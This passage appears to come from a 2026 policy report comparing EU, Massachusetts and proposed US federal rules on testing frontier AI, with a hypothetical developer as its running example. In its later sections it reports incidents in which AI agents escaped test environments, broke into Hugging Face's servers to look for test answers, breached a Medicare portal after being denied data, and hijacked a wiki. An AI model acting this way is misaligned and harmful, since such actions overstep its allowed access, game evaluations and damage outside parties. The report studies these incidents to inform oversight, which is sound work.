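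Under that chapter, Larkspur would send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, before release, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it would generally update the report at least every six months. It would also have to use independent external evaluators, unless the model was similar to one already shown to be safe or Larkspur had searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few evaluators exist, so the second exception is understandable, but it could excuse many companies.

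The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to their severity. Larkspur would have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or rights. If Larkspur learned on 3 September that someone had copied its weights, it would have to report the theft in Europe by 8 September, even if nobody had been harmed.

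Signatories disclose less to the public than to the regulator. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas the state laws generally require publication.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkspur, 3% would be $60 million, twenty times the largest single penalty in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three states can order this on the grounds that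 a model is dangerous.

### What Massachusetts would add

The Massachusetts provision is part of an unrelated $575 million economic development borrowing bill, which senators passed just after midnight on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated the previous day, sets out three duties for large frontier developers: a risk report at least every 180 days, a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days.

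Larkspur's risk report would closely resemble the one in the framework Anthropic had published a month earlier, but each update would also have to compare each risk's level with its level in the previous report.

The audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the evaluation is new. Larkspur's evaluator would have to independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. It would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, which the other state laws do not single out, and review Larkspur's latest risk report, much as under Anthropic's framework.

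The evaluator would also have much the same access as under that framework. It would have to publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to Larkspur, with only the redactions the law permits.

The two timetables do not align well. Larkspur would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. If it published reports on 1 March and 28 August, and each evaluation started as soon as it hired the evaluator, the evaluations would be at least 150 days apart. That exceeds the 120-day limit, so Larkspur would need another evaluation in between, or about four a year. It would need only three a year if it published a risk report every 120 days.

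Even this schedule wouldn't guarantee an outside evaluation before release. If Larkspur released a model the day after an evaluation ended, almost 120 days could pass before the next one and another 30 before the public saw the result, so customers might use the model for about five months first. Anthropic's framework could produce a similar delay, but Massachusetts would at least limit its length.

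Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the state also could not use an evaluator's findings to halt AI development. The attorney general would enforce the duties to commission and publish the evaluation, but if the evaluator concluded that Larkspur 5 posed a severe biological risk, Larkspur could legally keep selling it. Pressure to stop would have to come from customers, investors, insurers or other governments. That pressure might be considerable, since few companies would want to use a product with such a report, but it is much weaker than the power to block a model, which Amodei wants.

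The attorney general would also have to build up the supply of evaluators. The office would publish standards for their qualifications, explore a licensing system, support new organisations and, if the legislature provided money, arrange public or pooled funding. It could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and their record of finding real problems. Until other funding was available, developers could pay their evaluators at market rates, as long as payment did not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and disclose their funding to the attorney general, but they would still have an incentive to please developers who might not hire them again.

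The act's start dates need to be changed because the first evaluators might have no risk report to review and no official standards to meet. The audit and evaluation duties begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify, but the first risk report isn't due until 180 days after the act takes effect, and the attorney general has a year to develop the plan for evaluators.

| Law | Duty | Frequency | Who checks | What is published | Penalty |
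|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | Each release; incidents within 15 days | State officials; outside review is optional | Framework and release reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Each release; incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and release reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
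| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | As in New York, plus a compliance audit | Yearly audit; incidents within 72 hours | Third-party auditor | Also a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Before release, with later updates; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary | Up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
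| Massachusetts Senate provision (not law) | Risk report, compliance audit, independent evaluation | Every 180 days; yearly; every 120 days | Third-party auditors and evaluators | Redacted versions of all three | Attorney general enforces; no power to halt development on the findings |

### The companies divide

The developers that agreed on the Illinois law disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. OpenAI opposes it and wants states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

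OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that inconsistent state rules do not make anyone safer and that "it just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. The company also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers that worry legislators.

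The warning about delay is hard to reconcile with the amendment, which doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Reviews could still slow a release indirectly, by taking up time from the engineers who know the model best or by making executives nervous about a bad public report, though making executives nervous is arguably the purpose of the law. The complaint about frequency is stronger. An evaluator that must start again every four months may have little time for longer experiments, and its reports could be repetitive if Larkspur's models hadn't changed much. But AI changes a lot in four months, and a yearly evaluation could miss several new models.

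Inconsistency between state laws also burdens developers, though only modestly so far. The audits in Illinois and Massachusetts overlap so much that one auditor could probably do most of the work for both. The evaluation would add work, but it would not conflict with any other state's requirements.

### Before 5 January

The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the economic package, without any rules for frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. Both chambers appointed negotiators on 30 July to reconcile the versions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They include Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. New rules let legislators take up such compromises after the end of July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), so the talks have been able to continue through the autumn.

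On 3 December the bill was still stalled in negotiation. Representative Michlewitz, the House's chief budget negotiator, said legislators might not finish all twelve bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Both the House and Governor Maura Healey would have to accept the AI provisions. Healey did not include them in the original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state. The bill will die if the two chambers don't pass a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

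## What would a federal law in the United States add?

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risks from AI. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require reports from every frontier developer, audits of large ones, and regular assessments of the very largest by a licensed outsider. It would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model, which no official in California, New York or Illinois can do. But it would override much of what those states have enacted.

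### The June executive order

The federal system is mostly voluntary for now. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to new models before release. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported that the order sought to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that would evaluate frontier models, but that the office had no funding without Congress's approval.

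Voluntary reviews can still be useful because government scientists may know classified facts about weapons that a company's own testers don't. This gives careful developers a good reason to accept a review, but careless ones have less reason to. Any president can also withdraw an executive order.

### What developers would have to do

The US House of Representatives bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would cover Larkspur 5 but not Larkspur 4. The duties grow with the developer's size, and the top tier, "very large," starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Larkspur's revenue of $2 billion a year meets the first threshold, at $6 billion over three years. This example assumes that its AI spending meets the second.

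| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; notice of critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, a confidential summary every three months of the risks from internal use, and registration |
| Very large | Also continuing assessment by an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

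Much of this resembles the New York and Illinois laws, but the government would have more say over safety frameworks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review those requirements every year. The Under Secretary could in principle require Larkspur's biology tests to cover fixing failed experiments. This power could make the frameworks much better or produce the long checklist that Amodei fears.

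The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, counting theft of a model's weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. If a Larkspur agent broke out of its test environment and entered another company's database, Larkspur would probably have to report it, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Anthropic's framework apparently wouldn't require a report. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

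The public would learn little from these notices, because developers submit them confidentially and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The reports on new models are public, but those from smaller frontier developers might contain little about danger, because the risk assessments they must describe are those made under a safety framework, which only large developers must have. A smaller company could apparently comply by listing its model's release date, languages and intended use, without describing any test for catastrophic risk.

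The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkspur failed to publish a framework for 60 days, it could owe $60 million, as much as the maximum European fine for a company of its size. Breaking its own framework is also a violation, but if Larkspur skipped one promised test, a court might treat that as a single day's violation and fine it no more than $1 million. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

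### Licensing the evaluators

To become an IVO, an organisation must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will recommend and check corrections, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks.

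Larkspur would then hire one of the licensed IVOs. Suppose the IVO concludes that Larkspur 5's biology filters are too easy to bypass. It sends its report to Larkspur and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkspur can't withhold it from officials. Larkspur has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkspur must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it.

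However, the bill doesn't clearly require Larkspur to fix the filters. Larkspur could be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not responding to it, but not for selling a model that the IVO considers inadequately protected. The Under Secretary's regulations could add such a requirement, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise the IVO's main power would be publicity, as in Massachusetts. But if the danger were imminent, the IVO would have to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

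The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or broke its other duties under the bill;
- a change compromised its independence;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model it verified did not have acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

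The last ground is a promising answer to evaluator shopping. A lenient IVO might win more clients, but it would risk losing all of them at once. But the rule also gives an IVO a reason to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones hard to spot. It deters leniency only if someone discovers the mistake, and because catastrophes are rare, a bad IVO could keep its licence for years.

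Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An evaluator that was careless would owe them nothing. This protection has a sensible purpose, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could make them liable for a pandemic. But it leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for poor work.

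The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity got a licence. The first report could come six months after that, which would be about two years after the bill became law even if licensing took no time. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough independent IVOs.

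### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO has to decide whether a model's safeguards are acceptable, which under the bill means that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison must take into account the probability and magnitude of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is that a model passes if

p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … > q₁H₁ + q₂H₂ + …

where each B is a possible benefit and p its probability, and each H is a possible catastrophic harm and q its probability.

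Suppose Larkspur 5 has expected benefits of $20 billion a year, and its only serious danger is that it helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. At an illustrative $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of this is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily, but at 1 in 400 the expected harm is $25 billion and it fails. The threshold is 1 in 500, but no existing test can measure such a probability precisely.

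The test is also more permissive than it looks. A model with a 1 in 600 yearly chance of causing this pandemic would pass, even though the victims might never have used it. A useful enough model could also pass without cheap precautions. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $100 million. Larkspur should install it, but the bill's definition wouldn't require it to, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risks. A better test would be whether each available safeguard reduces expected harm by more than it costs. The bill would still need to give benefits some weight, because a rule that allowed no chance of catastrophe could block almost any powerful model.

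### The power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If Larkspur and its IVO both called the biological risk low but government scientists disagreed, the Secretary could still act. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could not intervene in that situation.

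Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkspur on 1 March, effective at once. Larkspur would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow them. Larkspur has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses by 15 April, but the Secretary can replace it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly with new findings each time.

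Larkspur could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Until then it could otherwise only ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, either at the hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose, or by applying to the Secretary to rescind the order. The Secretary would have to grant or refuse that application within 14 days. Forty-five days off the market would cost Larkspur about $250 million if all of its revenue came from Larkspur 5. A court could later overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

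The order would normally also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. This would stop Larkspur from making a small change and selling the model under another name.

The bill's definition of "imminent" is too loose for such a strong power. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a sufficiently large disaster. A Secretary could argue that a risk is present today even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would have the technical expertise, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by defining imminence by how soon the harm is likely to occur.

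### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government has already restricted models without such a law. In June 2026, the same month as the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By thezvi's account, the decision came with 90 minutes' notice and rested on an imminent risk that didn't exist. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the incident showed the need to address national security risks "in a transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way".

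The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the short notice, since the Secretary could still have declared the danger too imminent for any warning. But Anthropic would have received a written explanation and could have demanded a hearing. Congress would have received the order within three days, and the restriction would have had an expiry date.

The bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists this as a central feature of the emergency power. An administration could try to get around the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping a technology away from foreign rivals.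 A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

The June restrictions are a better argument for passing the bill with a tighter definition of imminence than for having no law. An administration that misjudged one emergency might misuse the bill's emergency power, but rejecting the bill would leave officials with the powers they used in June and developers without the bill's deadlines and hearings.

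### One rulebook or many

The sponsors first tried a much broader law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years, while letting states regulate its use. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the freeze could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft also offered CAISI $300 million and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, covered subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as workforce development and AI literacy.

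Large developers want preemption because they sell the same model in every state and would rather satisfy one regulator. OpenAI, for example, has complained that state rules are confusing. It wants Illinois's yearly audit to be the common standard, but the FRONTIER Act's assessments every six months would go well beyond that. The White House also argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

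Small developers have a different reason to want a federal law. The state laws on catastrophic risk don't cover most of them, but some other state laws have no size threshold. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, cites California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies, and a three-person team doesn't have billions of dollars in sales to cover the legal work. The June draft would have displaced AB 2013.

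The FRONTIER Act probably would not relieve small developers of the state laws that burden them most directly, because those laws are generally not about catastrophic risk. The Act would preempt state laws only on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations of those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. Narrowing the preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but it also removed much of what small developers stood to gain.

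The new preemption clause covers a narrower subject, but it drops the three-year limit and protects everyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only above 10^26 FLOP. Larkspur 4's developer would therefore have no federal duties for that model, and a state could not require catastrophic-risk reports or evaluations for it either. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models just as dangerous. Sponsors could easily fix this by limiting preemption to the developers and models that the federal law actually regulates.

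The bill is unclear about what would happen to existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The word "enforce" suggests that California would have to stop applying SB 53, but the state could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 aren't new. The Massachusetts evaluations would be much harder to defend.

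Safety groups fear that a federal law would prevent states from adding stronger protections, when it should only set a minimum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. In a congressional press release collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still asked for improvements.

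*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also welcomes the progress but objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. An employee could report stolen weights through the confidential channel the bill provides for the public, but that channel isn't designed for reporting a skipped test. The bill also doesn't protect employees from being fired for speaking up. California's protections might survive, since the preemption clause deals with disclosure by developers, not by their staff, but employees elsewhere might have none.

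Preemption also faces resistance from both parties. During an earlier push for it, Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defended the states' role in protecting consumers, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

As written, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than any of the three state laws, so the fear of a weak standard is mostly about later years. Three states enacted frontier AI laws within ten months, while Congress has been much slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If a new danger appeared after preemption took effect, states would have to wait for Congress or the Under Secretary to respond. The Under Secretary could update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but this power would help only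 if the administration at the time wanted to use it.

### Progress since July

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action.

On 16 September, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members of both parties urged House leaders to act quickly on AI bills. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) connects their letter to cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. Two of the signatories, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, have since proposed a different route. On 19 November, they and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their own AI safety legislation, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan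 AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic has also drafted a bill. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

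## Why require testing by law instead of relying on company promises?

None of these laws is necessary if developers would test their models properly anyway. The argument that they wouldn't has five premises:

1. Strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer has too little reason to prevent one.
2. A developer that tests carefully can lose time to rivals that don't.
3. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise.
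4. Companies may disclose dangerous incidents late or not at all.
5. Models are already capable enough for this to matter, or soon will be.

Even if all five are true, compulsory testing must also do something that alternatives such as punishing misuse, strengthening defences or letting victims sue can't do.

### Who bears the harm

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose Larkspur is worth $40 billion and is considering biology tests and filters that cost $100 million a year. The tests and filters would cut the yearly chance that its model helps someone start a pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, as in the previous section's example, the programme prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. But Larkspur's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Even if a pandemic would certainly bankrupt it, the programme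 saves them only $20 million a year in expected losses, so Larkspur wouldn't pay for it if it cared only about profit.

Real companies have other motives. Their executives would face the same pandemic as everyone else, and many of their staff care about safety. Customers also punish failures they can see, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but customer pressure is weakest for enormous disasters that have never happened. The premise is sound for catastrophic risks, though it shows only that developers need some outside pressure, not necessarily testing.

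### The cost of being careful alone

Suppose Larkspur has one rival, Teasel, and the next generation of models will earn $2 billion in profit. If both companies release at the same time, they split the profit equally. If one releases three months earlier, it gets $1.4 billion and the other gets $600 million. Thorough testing takes three months and costs $100 million. Each rushed release costs both companies $200 million in expected sales, because an accident would scare customers away from the whole industry.

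| | Teasel tests | Teasel rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur tests | Larkspur $900m, Teasel $900m | Larkspur $300m, Teasel $1,200m |
| Larkspur rushes | Larkspur $1,200m, Teasel $300m | Larkspur $600m, Teasel $600m |

Larkspur earns $300 million more by rushing than by testing, whether Teasel tests or rushes. Teasel faces the same choice, so both rush and each earns $600 million, although each would have earned $900 million if both had tested. Both companies could therefore earn more under a law that requires them to test.

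But the law needs a large enough penalty, which in this example means an expected fine of more than $300 million for skipping the tests. New York or Illinois could fine a company at most $3 million for one violation, and the European maximum for Larkspur is $60 million. Bad publicity would also discourage violations, but the power to keep an untested model off the market would probably matter more than any of these fines.

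The example also assumes that a company gains more from releasing a model early than from being trusted. If customers would pay enough extra for a well-tested model, companies would not face the dilemma. Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI, for example, delayed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack in July.

People inside the industry nevertheless describe the pressure as real. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor, though a company that didn't want to slow down would also have reason to say this. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). An international effort makes sense because a US law can bind every company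 that sells models in the United States, but not a foreign laboratory that uses its models at home.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

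Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: the company often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, the federal government had done little about safety, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections and began publishing risk reports.

The old promise was never absolute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe a footnote that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, they note, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow, but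 that if the real problem is competition, then by its own reasoning Anthropic must push harder for regulation. Its June framework was a step toward doing so.

This episode is good evidence that voluntary promises are least reliable when they become hard to keep. It supports transparency laws less strongly, because California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and didn't prevent the change. SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own frameworks. To prevent such changes, a law would have to set minimum standards itself, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. Legislators could still weaken that law, but a company couldn't do so by publishing a new version of its framework.

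### Late news of accidents

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

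The Australian government lost time too. Its staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The Hugging Face attack was a failure of detection more than disclosure. OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could exploit software, and agents escaped from their isolated computers. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. But one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching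 the internet in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that earlier activity was.

A third case looks worse for voluntary disclosure. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

A reporting law would have helped in only some of these cases. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within the 72 hours that New York will allow. The state laws probably wouldn't have required a report on the Medicare breach, since they generally cover a loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the US government by mid-August, but the bill wouldn't have required it to tell Australia. A better rule would also require prompt notice to the victim.

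The Hugging Face attack began during a safety test, so compulsory testing could cause more accidents of this kind. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also reported an accident, in which its agents had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its riskiest tests, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It has since restricted agents' internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. A law that requires dangerous tests should also require precautions like these.

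### How dangerous are the models?

The best recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, mock computer networks that testers ask a model to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, AISI had built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, and protections such as single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches for intruders. Nobody deliberately planted a way in. The model started on an attacker's machine without a login for the company's network,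 and had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that gives control of the research network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra had twelve completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

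| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. But the result doesn't show that anyone with $168 can break into a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer computers, which AISI had meant them to do first.

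Unlike most companies' networks, the range was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, though such machines usually make an attack easier. Stealing one password hash is also far less harmful than killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. But AISI notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human help could improve the attackers' results.

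Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the highest level, "Elite."

Real attacks have changed more slowly. In September, officials still hadn't seen a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But these attacks used known weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so compulsory tests of the newest frontier models would probably have done little to stop them.

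The premise is therefore strong for cyber capability, weaker for the amount of harm so far, and weakest for biology. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results.

### Regulating use, not development

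The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups and wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. In the firm's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, its policy staff say that critics mistake this for a call for no regulation. They want governments to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law against people who break it with AI. They also warn that five people in a garage can't comply with rules written for companies with a thousand compliance staff, and say that strict licensing left the United States with only two or three new nuclear power plants in fifty years.

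This approach works well for fraud or discrimination, where a court can identify the offender and order compensation for the victim. It works badly when nobody intended the harm. No user told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or Medicare, and both incidents happened inside the developer's own operations. It also works badly against someone who is willing to die in an attack, or whose attack does damage that no punishment can repair.

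The nuclear example is a fair warning about licensing, because an agency that gets blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful products has a reason to refuse everything. But most of the 2026 proposals don't require permission for each model, so the comparison is more relevant to how they might change later.

### Spending on resilience

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting advanced models gains little time. By one estimate, open models were then six to nine months behind closed ones, so an open model with Mythos's abilities would appear within a year. Meanwhile, restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. The essay favours improving software patching and other defences instead, and criticises the Trump administration for proposing to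 cut the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson from the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that he wants "broad access to AI for every defender".

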